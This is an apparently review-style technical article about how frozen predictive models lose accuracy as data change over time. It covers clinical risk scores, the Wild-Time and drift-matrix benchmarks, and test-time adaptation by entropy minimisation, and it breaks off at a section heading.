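# Frozen predictive models and test-time adaptation when data change over time

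## Frozen models, change over time and test-time adaptation

A predictive model is a function fitted to past examples. It takes an input, such as a patient's record or the last few days of electricity readings, and returns a prediction, such as a probability of death or tomorrow's demand. Developers usually train a model once, freeze it and run it unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this train-then-infer. But the source of the inputs keeps changing. Patients get older, farmland turns into suburbs, and a model fitted to earlier data tends to lose accuracy. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) says predictive models often have an "expiration date". Test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it is in use to try to limit this loss of accuracy, mostly without access to the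 correct answers.

EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, is a well-documented example of a model that became less accurate over time. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the formula's average estimate was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average estimate had risen to 7.6%. The formula's calibration, the match between estimated risks and observed frequencies, had therefore worsened, with the average estimate going from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. The formula still ranked patients about as well as before. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than a patient who survived,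 moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

These errors matter once staff act on a threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* considers a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, still in use in 2017 to 2019, and set to raise an alarm at 10% risk. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

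### Three ways for the data to change

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label (the true outcome) and $P_t(x, y)$ for their joint probability distribution at time $t$, with $P_0$ as the distribution behind the training data. Temporal distribution shift means that $P_t$ differs from $P_0$. Often the change is gradual, and Schirmer and colleagues build this into their definition by putting an upper limit on the distance between one time step's distribution and the next. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

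$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y),$$

and Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, sort shifts by which factor moves.

In covariate shift, $P_t(x)$ changes while $P_t(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, more old patients may come to surgery, while the risk for a patient with a given record does not change. A model that was accurate for every sort of patient would stay calibrated. A real model can lose calibration when more inputs fall in regions it fits badly, typically those with few training examples.

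In label shift, the class frequencies $P_t(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P_t(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive. With mortality at 5%, a patient with the finding has a 24% risk of death. If mortality halves and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule gives 13%, so a formula that still returns 24% gives nearly twice the true risk. For an outcome with two values, pure label shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so a frozen model loses calibration but still ranks patients as well as before.

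Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts sepsis partly from whether a physician ordered a lactate test. If a new policy makes the test routine, an order no longer reflects a physician's suspicion, and the same record corresponds to a lower risk of sepsis.

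These categories overlap. The lactate policy changes both the inputs and their meaning. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that $P(y)$ cannot change unless $P(x)$ or $P(y \mid x)$ also changes. As the worked example shows, label shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, but only through the class frequencies, so anyone who knew the new frequencies could correct for it with Bayes' rule. Concept drift has no such general correction.

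Usage of "concept drift" also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, and distinguishes "virtual" drift, in $P_t(x)$ alone, from "actual" drift, in $P_t(y \mid x)$. Reserving the term for actual drift is more practical when deciding whether to adapt, because a method that copes with an older patient population, a change in $P_t(x)$, may be unable to detect that better surgery has changed $P_t(y \mid x)$.

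EuroSCORE's history looks like covariate shift and concept drift together. The average age of patients rose, as did the share with a recent heart attack, which explains the higher estimates. Pure label shift would have lowered the average estimate, because with fewer deaths, and no change in the characteristics of those who died or those who survived, the average patient would have looked healthier. Covariate shift alone does not easily explain why deaths fell while the score rose and still ranked patients well. The remaining explanation is that a patient with a given record became safer to operate on, and the original analysts pointed to improvements in anaesthetic, surgical and postoperative care. The pattern also holds within a single age band. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 2002 to 2016, the mean EuroSCORE of patients aged 70 to 79 rose from 7.9 to 10.6 while their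 hospital mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

Sometimes the model itself causes the drift. Van Calster and colleagues note that if staff respond to a high score with effective treatment, they prevent some of the deaths that the score predicted, which makes the model's estimates wrong.

### What stays fixed in a frozen model

A frozen model is a deployed model whose parameters and stored normalisation statistics do not change during use. The parameters are the numbers fitted during training, such as the weights of a neural network or the coefficients of a risk formula. Changing the stored statistics can change a network's behaviour even if all its weights stay the same.

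Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. A network turns its input into successive sets of intermediate numbers, or activations, and a batch normalisation layer rescales each activation $a$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of examples, and the layer keeps running averages of both. A frozen network applies those stored averages to everything it later receives. One of the earliest forms of test-time adaptation replaces them with batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current test batch.

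Suppose an activation had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in training, and a new camera adds 4 to every value. A typical image now produces 14. If we ignore $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, normalizing with the stored statistics gives $(14-10)/2 = 2$, which was unusual in training. The test batch's mean is 14, so using it instead gives 0 and removes the camera's effect. But a batch can also average 14 because all its images belong to a class for which 14 is normal, and subtracting the mean then removes the evidence that identified the class. The mean is also a noisy estimate when the batch contains only a few images. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on satellite images, the methods that depend on batch statistics did little better than random guessing at the smallest batch sizes.

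Batch statistics also make the answer for one image depend on the other images in the same batch. A frozen model has no such dependence. It matches what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, calls a "locked" algorithm. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines this as an algorithm that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use.

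A frozen model's predictions can still change a great deal because it receives new inputs. EuroSCORE's average estimate rose by two percentage points with no change to the formula. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) studies forecasters that predict the next 24 observations from the latest 96. The input window moves forward at every step, so a forecaster with fixed weights responds to recent levels and swings to the extent that it learned to in training. A frozen model can also have short-term memory. Niu and colleagues say that test-time learning does not include the hidden states that a sequence model computes during ordinary inference. They count a state only if a method deliberately rewrites it in response to test data and then reuses it.

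The term "frozen encoder", unlike "frozen model", describes a way of training in which developers keep a large pretrained network fixed and fit a small output layer on top of it. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained a network on hospital records, froze its weights, and fitted a separate logistic regression on its outputs for each of four tasks, including predicting death in hospital. They fitted these regressions to admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021 without further updates, so each complete predictor was also a frozen model. If they had refitted the regressions every month, the predictors would no longer have been frozen models, even though the encoder stayed frozen.

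### What test-time adaptation adjusts, and from what

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a deployed model, or a small module attached to it, from the data that it meets during use. Niu and colleagues write the general step as

$$\phi^{+} = \mathrm{Update}(\phi;\, D, F),$$

where $\phi$ is the part of the system that the method may overwrite, $D$ stands for the test inputs and $F$ for any outside feedback, possibly none. The updated $\phi$ then serves the same running system. It may be the full set of weights, the normalisation statistics or the last layer of a classifier. It may also be an adapter, a small trainable module that corrects the inputs or outputs of a model whose own weights stay put. Forecasting papers often call that inner model frozen, which is true of the part and misleading about the whole: the system with its adapter changes with use, and the proper frozen baseline is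 the inner model running alone.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, He and Tan (2023) define test-time adaptation broadly, including methods that adapt to an entire test set before making any prediction. A deployed model cannot do this because most of its test data has not arrived yet. It can adapt to each batch separately, or to a stream in which each batch arrives once and the model uses what it learned from earlier batches to handle later ones.

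In image classification, test-time adaptation usually relies on unlabelled inputs alone. The most common substitute for the missing labels is entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model so that its predictions on test data become more confident. Unlabelled data can reveal only some kinds of change. With EuroSCORE, for example, the records of incoming patients can show that the population has aged, but not that patients of a given kind are now less likely to die after surgery.

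In forecasting, the true values arrive without anyone having to label the data. After 24 steps, all the true values for a 24-step forecast are known, and they form a matured label that can be used to update the model. The label arrives late, but it gives a direct measure of the model's error, whatever kind of shift caused it. A hospital risk score falls somewhere between the two cases, because the hospital learns who died, but only when each stay ends.

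Test-time adaptation is easy to confuse with several neighbouring practices. Scheduled retraining fits a new version of the model offline on accumulated labelled data and then swaps it in, which in medicine may require a regulator's approval. Continual learning with labels keeps training a model on a stream of labelled examples and tries to retain what it learned earlier; the FDA's glossary of digital health terms contrasts such models with locked ones. Forecasting adapters that learn from matured labels are very similar to continual learning, and the distinction rests mostly on how little the adapters change and how immediate their purpose is. Training for robustness before deployment, which includes domain generalisation, uses only data available beforehand and produces a model that then runs unchanged. It aims to build a better frozen model, which gives adaptation a stronger baseline to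 beat.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Experiments in this field use the source model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation, as the frozen baseline. The adapted version has to start from the same source model, or differences in training will look like effects of adaptation. Fentazi and colleagues found that the training recipe alone changed a frozen forecaster's error by up to a factor of 25, more than any adaptation effect they measured.

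Even when methods share a starting point, a weak source model makes adaptation look good. On ETTh2, one of the paper's data sets, a frozen PatchTST forecaster had a mean squared error of 6.80, which the paper's own adapter cut by three quarters, to 1.71. A simpler frozen forecaster, DLinear, scored 1.29 on the same series, and repeating the last observed value scored 1.12. The sensible choice for this series was therefore not to use PatchTST, with or without the adapter.

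The data must also be in time order, because a random split puts examples from later years into the training set and removes the shift under study. Schirmer and colleagues, for example, trained on American school portraits from 1930 to 1969 and tested on those from 1970 to 2013. Order within a period also matters, because many methods do better when classes are evenly shuffled than when similar cases arrive in runs, as they tend to in real streams.

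No update may use a label from the future. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), which audits a benchmark for predictions on changing networks, gives a rule for predictions made at time $t_q$. Every recorded event among the model's inputs must date from before $t_q$, and every earlier label among them must have become available by $t_q$. The date when a label became available is easy to get wrong. If a hospital database files each death under the date of admission, an evaluation that sorts by that date gives the model outcomes that were not yet known. The same mistake has been common in forecasting, where an adapter may receive all the true values of a multi-step forecast one step after the forecast is made. Fentazi and colleagues found that such leaks inflated the apparent gains of simple adapters by up to 110%, and *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026)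 removed leakage from several published methods before comparing them with its own.

Finally, researchers must choose an adaptation method's learning rate and other hyperparameters in advance and without test labels, because a deployed system has no labelled test set to tune them on. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how this affects accuracy on CIFAR100-C, a set of artificially corrupted images in 100 classes. The source model classified 53.55% correctly. Tent, the best-known entropy method, reached 60.16% with settings chosen using the test labels. With the settings that gave the most confident predictions, it scored 5.32%, because a model can be very confident while assigning nearly everything to one class. Other rules that don't use test labels did much better, and choosing by accuracy on held-out source data gave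 59.93%.

A frozen model has no adaptation settings to tune, so choosing settings using test labels can only make adaptation look better. Schirmer and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each competing method on the newly studied data sets and reported the best result. If they chose the best settings by test accuracy, the reported gains are upper estimates, and any case in which the frozen model still did better is stronger evidence for leaving it unchanged.

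## How much accuracy frozen models lose over the years

Until 2022, most studies of ageing models each covered one kind of data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, combined five dated data sets into a benchmark with six prediction tasks. For each task they chose a cut-off year, trained a model on the data up to that point, froze it and tested it on the years that followed. They also tested it on examples held back from the training years (a tenth, or a fifth for hospital records), which gives an in-period score to compare with the later one.

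The table shows their results for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all past examples and ignores their dates.

| Task | Training years | Later years | In-period score | Later score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: male or female, from a school portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time: land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
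| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| HuffPost: news topic, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
| arXiv: subject category, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

Five of the scores are accuracies in percent. The score for deaths in hospital is the AUC, also called the c-statistic, where 50 means guessing and 100 means a perfect ranking. The years for FMoW-Time are reconstructed from the image counts in the paper's appendix, which match training on 2002 to 2012 and testing on 2013 to 2017. The paper's main text gives 2015 as the end of training, and its appendix gives 2013.

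The average loss over the six tasks is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-period score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which does not match these figures. The average loss is 17.7 points, or about 22%, if each task's worst later period is used instead of its average over later periods.

An average over such different scales is only a rough guide. Guessing would score about 50% on Yearbook and less than 2% on FMoW-Time, which has 62 classes. The loss on Yearbook is therefore almost two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing, and the loss in mortality AUC is 44% of that model's advantage. The mortality result is also the least certain, because models that scored almost the same on in-period data scored very differently on later data. Over three training runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.6 points for in-period data and 9 points for later data.

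These figures probably overstate how fast a typical model loses accuracy. Yao and colleagues wanted a hard test for new methods, so they admitted only data sets with a clear drop. They then tried cut-offs that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and kept the one with the largest gap. They left out a set of weather records because a model trained on earlier months classified later precipitation almost as well (46.08%) as a model trained on all months (47.56%). However, they also rejected a set of drug-binding measurements with a large drop, because the drop was too sudden. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.36 for a model trained on the past and 0.72 for one trained on all years.

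On FMoW-Time and the hospital tasks, scores fell as the test data came from later periods, further from the training data. But on Yearbook, scores went up and down over time, and models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

### Training methods meant to last

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives. All 13 methods produce a model that then stays frozen. Continual-learning methods train on past data one period at a time, which tilts the final model towards recent years. Invariant-learning methods are designed to find patterns that hold in every period. The remaining methods pretrain on images without their labels, or average the network's weights from different points in training. None of the alternatives beat ordinary training on more than three of the six tasks, and none beat it on FMoW-Time.

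On the arXiv task, all four continual-learning methods classified just over 50% of later papers correctly, against 46% for ordinary training, but they were about two points less accurate on papers from the training period. When predicting deaths in hospital, the same four methods had AUCs of 62 to 63 on later data, roughly ten points below ordinary training. A developer would have had to know in advance whether the methods would help or hurt on a given task.

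Three years later the picture had changed little. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to build a future model out of a series of past ones. They trained a network on each period in turn, starting from the previous period's weights, and saved the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$. They then tried averaging the saved weights, shrinking the latest weights by a constant factor, and extending the latest trend:

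$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between two saved models and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They chose $\alpha$ using past data only. No method consistently beat the latest model $\theta_t$ left as it was, either on news text or on Wild-Time's four non-medical data sets. Extending the trend did worst. In one experiment Madaan and colleagues even tuned $\alpha$ on data from the future, and the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means stepping back against the trend.

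Shrinking the weights helped on news text but not on the Wild-Time data. On the same news data, a summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, and then frozen had a perplexity about 30% higher on later months than a model updated every month. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

Reweighting the training data has had a more encouraging result. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, give the data from $k$ periods back the weight

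$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_1}{K} + \alpha_2\,\mathbf{1}[k=1] + \alpha_3\,\frac{\rho^{\,k-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho^{\,j-1}},$$

where $K$ is the number of past periods, $\rho$ is a rate of decay and the three shares $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ add up to one. The formula blends three common habits: pooling all the data, using only the latest period, and letting older data fade gradually. Cross-validation picks the blend. Jeong and colleagues took the trained Yearbook networks that Wild-Time's developers had published, kept their internal features and fitted a new output layer with these weights. Later accuracy for ordinary training rose from 80.93% to 84.03%, and ten of the eleven methods improved.

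However, the evidence comes from one data set. It also compares refitted networks with the originals, so some of the gain may come from refitting the layer rather than from the weights.

### Drift matrices

A single cut-off gives a single gap, and Wild-Time's cut-offs were chosen to make that gap large. A drift matrix repeats the experiment for every possible cut-off. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, divide the timeline into $K$ periods and train one model $f_i$ for each period $i$, on all the data up to and including that period. They then test every model on every period:

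$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{perf}(f_i, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ is the data from period $j$ and "perf" is accuracy or whatever score suits the task. For periods that a model has trained on, they use the 30% of examples that they held back. For later periods they use everything.

Here is an invented example with four periods and accuracies in percent, leaving out the tests on earlier periods.

| Trained through | Tested on 1 | Tested on 2 | Tested on 3 | Tested on 4 |
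|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 84 | 72 | 66 |
| Period 2 | | 88 | 80 | 72 |
| Period 3 | | | 80 | 76 |
| Period 4 | | | | 78 |

The diagonal gives each model's score on the period in which its training ended, and these scores average 84. The six cells to the right of the diagonal give the frozen models' scores on later data, which average 75. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference, here 9 points, the decay.

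The study includes such matrices for 21 models on Yearbook, using 104 yearly periods between 1905 and 2013. Twelve were trained on the portraits alone and belong to four families, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the image as a list of pixel values. A convolutional network (CNN) detects small local patterns anywhere in the image, and a residual network (ResNet) is a CNN with shortcuts between layers that make deep versions easier to train. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The other nine models were frozen encoders pretrained on other images.

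The table shows a selection of results. Each in-period score is the later score plus the decay. The last column shows the decay as a share of the model's in-period advantage over guessing, assuming guessing scores 50%.

| Model | In-period accuracy | Later accuracy | Decay | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| MLP, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
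| CNN, small | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
| CNN, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| ViT, large | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen encoder) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen encoder) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |

In raw points, the medium and large CNNs and the large ResNet lost the most, about 14 each. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4, and the smallest MLP lost 7.1.

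### Does architecture explain the decay?

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into an architecture about what matters in the data. A CNN's bias towards local detail helps it find the cues that best separate male from female portraits in the training years, but those cues, such as hairstyles, are also the first to change. They support this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. As training extended from 1950 to 1970, the marked pixels for the large CNN narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while those for the MLP stayed spread over the whole image.

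The explanation is plausible, but the Yearbook results fit a simpler one about equally well, which is that models with higher in-period accuracy had more accuracy to lose. All 13 models with a decay below 11 points had an in-period accuracy below 80%, and all eight with a decay above 12 points had an in-period accuracy above 84%. The small MLP decayed least partly because its accuracy was low to begin with. It lost a slightly larger share of its advantage over guessing than the large CNN did, and DINOv3-S, the steadiest frozen encoder, lost half of its advantage.

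Model size also affects how much accuracy is lost, as Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet all decayed less than the larger versions. At around 100,000 parameters, the MLP lost 7.1 points and the CNN 12.3, a gap that looks like an effect of architecture. But at 2.1 million parameters, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points. The large MLP, which has no built-in preference for local detail, decayed as much as the small CNN.

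The way decay is averaged is also a problem, because the later average gives more weight to models with earlier cut-offs. A model trained only on the first period contributes one cell to the diagonal and 103 to the later average, while a model trained through the second-to-last period contributes one cell to each. If every cell is filled, the earliest quarter of the cut-offs supplies 44% of the later cells, and these models have the least training data. Yao and colleagues left out the years before 1930 because they held so few portraits, and in Holzinger and Colletti's results, models trained only on 1905 did no better than chance on every later period. So the measure would show some decay even if no model lost accuracy over time. Suppose four successive models had accuracies of 60, 80, 90 and 90 on every period. The diagonal would average 80 and the later cells 71.7, giving a decay of 8.3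 points even though each model's accuracy stayed constant.

Comparing models at one cut-off at a time avoids this and changes the ranking. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost the most accuracy, 21.4 points on average, followed by the vision transformers with 20.3. CNNs lost 16.7, ResNets 16.2 and MLPs 12.4. The frozen encoders had started lower than the CNNs (88.6% against 97.0%), so a low starting point does not always mean a small loss.

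The text results are similarly mixed. For Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models predicted the star rating from the wording. The score was a mean squared error that counts each rating level equally, so lower is better. Every model used some form of frozen encoder, because the half-year periods held too few reviews to train a text encoder from scratch. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest in-period errors, but their errors grew fastest, by up to 0.128. A simpler network that ignores word order started with an error of about 0.76, which rose by 0.075 to 0.089. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained encoder with only an output layer on top, rose by just 0.043.

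For cut-offs in early 2014, the ranking reversed, as the inductive-bias explanation would predict. The recurrent networks' later error averaged 1.10, against 0.99 for the networks that ignore word order. For cut-offs from 2017 on, the recurrent networks stayed ahead. Over the whole matrix, a small transformer had the lowest later error (0.776) and was also among the best in-period. On Yearbook, the large CNN had the highest later accuracy of all 21 models despite having nearly the largest decay. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers not to choose an architecture by in-period score alone. Choosing by the smallest decay would be worse, because it would have selected the small MLP, which was 17 points less accurate on later portraits.

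On arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, the model families hardly differed. The models assigned papers to seven subject areas using the title and abstract, with an in-period AUC of about 97 to 98, and most lost around three points. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on Amazon reviews, lost 6.5 points here, more than all but one other model. Steadiness evidently depends on the task as much as on the encoder. The losses may also be smaller than a developer in 2000 would have seen, because most of these models use representations from RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. Even a model "trained up to 2000" therefore used an encoder that had already been trained on some later vocabulary.

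Wild-Time's arXiv task, in which models sort papers into 172 categories from the title alone, showed a larger drop in accuracy on very similar material. How finely a model must distinguish between categories seems to matter at least as much as its architecture.

### Harder data or an outdated model

A frozen model's score can fall because the model is out of date, but also because later examples are harder for any model, including one trained on them. For example, if boys and girls start to wear their hair alike, their portraits become harder to tell apart, even for a model trained on recent portraits. This matters when choosing whether to freeze or adapt a model, because an update can at best recover the accuracy lost to being out of date.

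Yearbook's portraits are harder in some years than in others, which can lower a model's accuracy even when it is up to date. The large CNN trained up to 1944 scored 97.1% on held-back portraits from 1944. The same network trained up to 1978 scored only 85.9% on portraits from 1978, although its training data included pictures from that year. It then averaged 91.4% on the years after 1978, when the portraits were easier again.

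To check whether the later examples were simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of all years and tested it on the same later data. If the examples were harder, this model should also have scored badly. Its AUC on the mortality task was 91.0, compared with 72.9 for the model trained on past data, and its accuracy on Yearbook was 94.6%. Most of the loss on these two tasks therefore seems to come from outdated training data. On the readmission task, however, training on all years gave 57.2%, lower than the 61.3% from past data alone, so the check offers no evidence that outdated data caused the loss of nearly 12 points. Yao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that difficulty does not explain the gap on any task.

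The mixed scores may also be too high. Wild-Time's later test sets contain every example from their years, so unless Yao and colleagues removed the overlap, the second model was trained on many of its test examples.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose a more general way to separate the two causes. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy on data from time $\tau$ of a model whose training ended at time $t$. The transfer ratio is

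$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

capped at 1. It compares the old model with a fresh one on the same data, so if the data become harder for both, the ratio need not fall.

In the invented matrix above, the model from period 1 drops 24 points by period 4, from 90% to 66%. The fresh model in period 4 scores only 78%, so half of that drop reflects harder data. The ratios for periods 2, 3 and 4 are $84/88 = 0.95$, $72/80 = 0.90$ and $66/78 = 0.85$.

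Iovine and colleagues give a real example from Yearbook around 1970, where Wild-Time also splits the data. The old model's accuracy was about 99% in-period and about 77% later, a gap of 22 points. It was still about 90% as accurate as fresh models on the later data, so the fresh models must have scored around 86%. By this estimate, some 13 of the 22 points came from harder portraits and only 9 from the model's age. The share due to difficulty is much larger than Yao and colleagues' check suggests, perhaps because a fresh model here trains on far less data than the mixed model did.

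Across all Yearbook cut-offs, ordinary training averaged 94.7% accuracy within the training period and 91.8% on later years. The gap was 2.9 points, compared with 18.5 in Wild-Time's fixed split, so the choice of cut-off can matter a lot, although part of the difference probably comes from testing on years closer to the training data.

The transfer ratio leads to an estimate of how long a model stays usable. For a chosen threshold $\delta$, the stability horizon is

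$$SH_\delta(t) = \max\{h \ge 0 : g(t, t+h) \ge \delta\},$$

the largest number of steps ahead at which the old model still has at least a fraction $\delta$ of the fresh model's accuracy. For the model from period 1, with ratios of 0.955, 0.90 and 0.846, a threshold of 0.95 gives a horizon of one period, 0.9 gives two, and 0.8 gives all three. The definition has a gap: a model that fell below the threshold and later recovered would count as stable throughout, which could easily happen on data as uneven as Yearbook.

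On FMoW-Time, Iovine and colleagues trained a network year by year, saved it after each of ten years and tested each saved copy on the next six. With $\delta = 0.6$, the average stability horizon was 5.1 years. But the network classified only 32.5% of images correctly in-period, compared with 58% for Wild-Time's model, which had trained on eleven years of data together. Sixty per cent of 32.5% is 19.5%, so a copy that classified only about one satellite image in five correctly would still count as stable.

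A stricter threshold would probably give a much shorter horizon. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 for users who can accept a 10% loss, but over the years tested this network kept only 75.9% of the fresh model's accuracy on average. The threshold can also affect which method looks best. Synaptic Intelligence, a continual-learning method that protects weights important for earlier data, kept more of the fresh model's accuracy (80.1%) but had a shorter horizon (4.8 years) at the 0.6 threshold. Four of the ten horizons behind the 5.1-year average were six years, the longest the test could record.

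The fresh model can also have far more training data than the frozen one. Wild-Time has 1,455 training images from 2002 and 21,404 from 2012. A model trained only on the 2002 images may do worse on later images because it saw so few, and the transfer ratio would not separate that effect from ageing.

Iovine and colleagues also define a drift horizon, which estimates when a decline first becomes noticeable. It adds up the changes in accuracy since training,

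$$S_h = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t,t+h) - A(t,t)| - \epsilon\bigr), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and records the first step at which $S_h$ exceeds a limit $\lambda$. The small allowance $\epsilon$ absorbs random fluctuation. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.15$, the period-1 model in the example has $S_1 = 0.04$ and $S_2 = 0.20$, so its drift horizon is two periods. Unlike the transfer ratio, this sum uses raw accuracy, so harder data can trigger it. So can an improvement, because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

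With $\lambda = 0.15$, the same FMoW-Time network had an average drift horizon of 6.4 years. Eight of the ten values in that average are 7, which Iovine and colleagues enter when the sum does not cross the limit within the six years tested. For the other two models, the sum crossed the limit after two and six years.

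## Entropy minimisation and the methods built on it

Entropy minimisation is the usual way to try to recover an outdated image classifier's lost accuracy without labels. Researchers developed it mostly on photographs they had deliberately damaged with noise, blur, fog or compression. The standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, each contain 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Most of the evidence for entropy minimisation therefore concerns abrupt damage to images and is less informative about gradual change over years.

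### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the first method to rely on entropy alone during testing. It needs a trained classifier with normalisation layers and a stream of unlabelled images, which it handles one batch at a time:

1. Tent replaces the stored means and variances in each normalisation layer with batch statistics.
2. The network gives each image a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$, and the most probable class is the prediction.
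3. Tent measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, and averages this over the batch. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally probable.
4. Tent takes one step of gradient descent to lower the average entropy, changing only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each normalisation layer.

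The step comes after the prediction, so it affects only later batches. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried updating all the weights, but this never did better than the source model.

Tent minimises entropy because, on CIFAR-100-C, confident predictions were more often correct and heavier corruption made predictions less confident. These patterns do not guarantee that lowering entropy will lower error. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy after adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in supervised loss, which measures error using the true labels.

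### One gradient step with two classes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the logit, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of A. The gradient of the entropy is then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

A prediction of 0.60 for A has $z = 0.405$ and a gradient of $-0.097$. One gradient-descent step of size 1 therefore raises $z$ to 0.503 and the probability to 0.62. The true class does not appear in the formula, so this happens whether or not A is correct. If the true class were B and the label were available, a step of the same size on the usual training loss would lower the probability of A to 0.45.

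The push from entropy minimisation is zero at a probability of 0.5, strongest at about 0.82, and weak again close to 1. A wrong prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.92, and repeated steps only make it more extreme. *CAMA* (2026) proves that, with more than two classes, a step on the logits widens the top class's lead over every other class.

Tent can change predictions because all images share the same scales and shifts. If each image had its own logit to adjust, entropy minimisation could only make the existing predictions more confident. Suppose a batch contains three images with a probability of 0.90 for A and one with a probability of 0.60 for B, and the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to all four logits. The three confident images contribute more to the gradient of the average entropy than the fourth does, so one gradient step of size 1 lowers the fourth image's probability of B from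 0.60 to 0.57. After four steps, its prediction changes to A.

The update corrects an error if the fourth image belongs to A and the corruption had obscured this. If the image belongs to B, the update introduces an error, and the next batch starts from a model that is more biased towards A. *CAMA* shows that, in the extreme case where every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average entropy. At an entropy of 0.1 this bound is 90%, so driving the entropy towards zero in this case collapses the predictions onto one class.

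### Batch statistics or entropy

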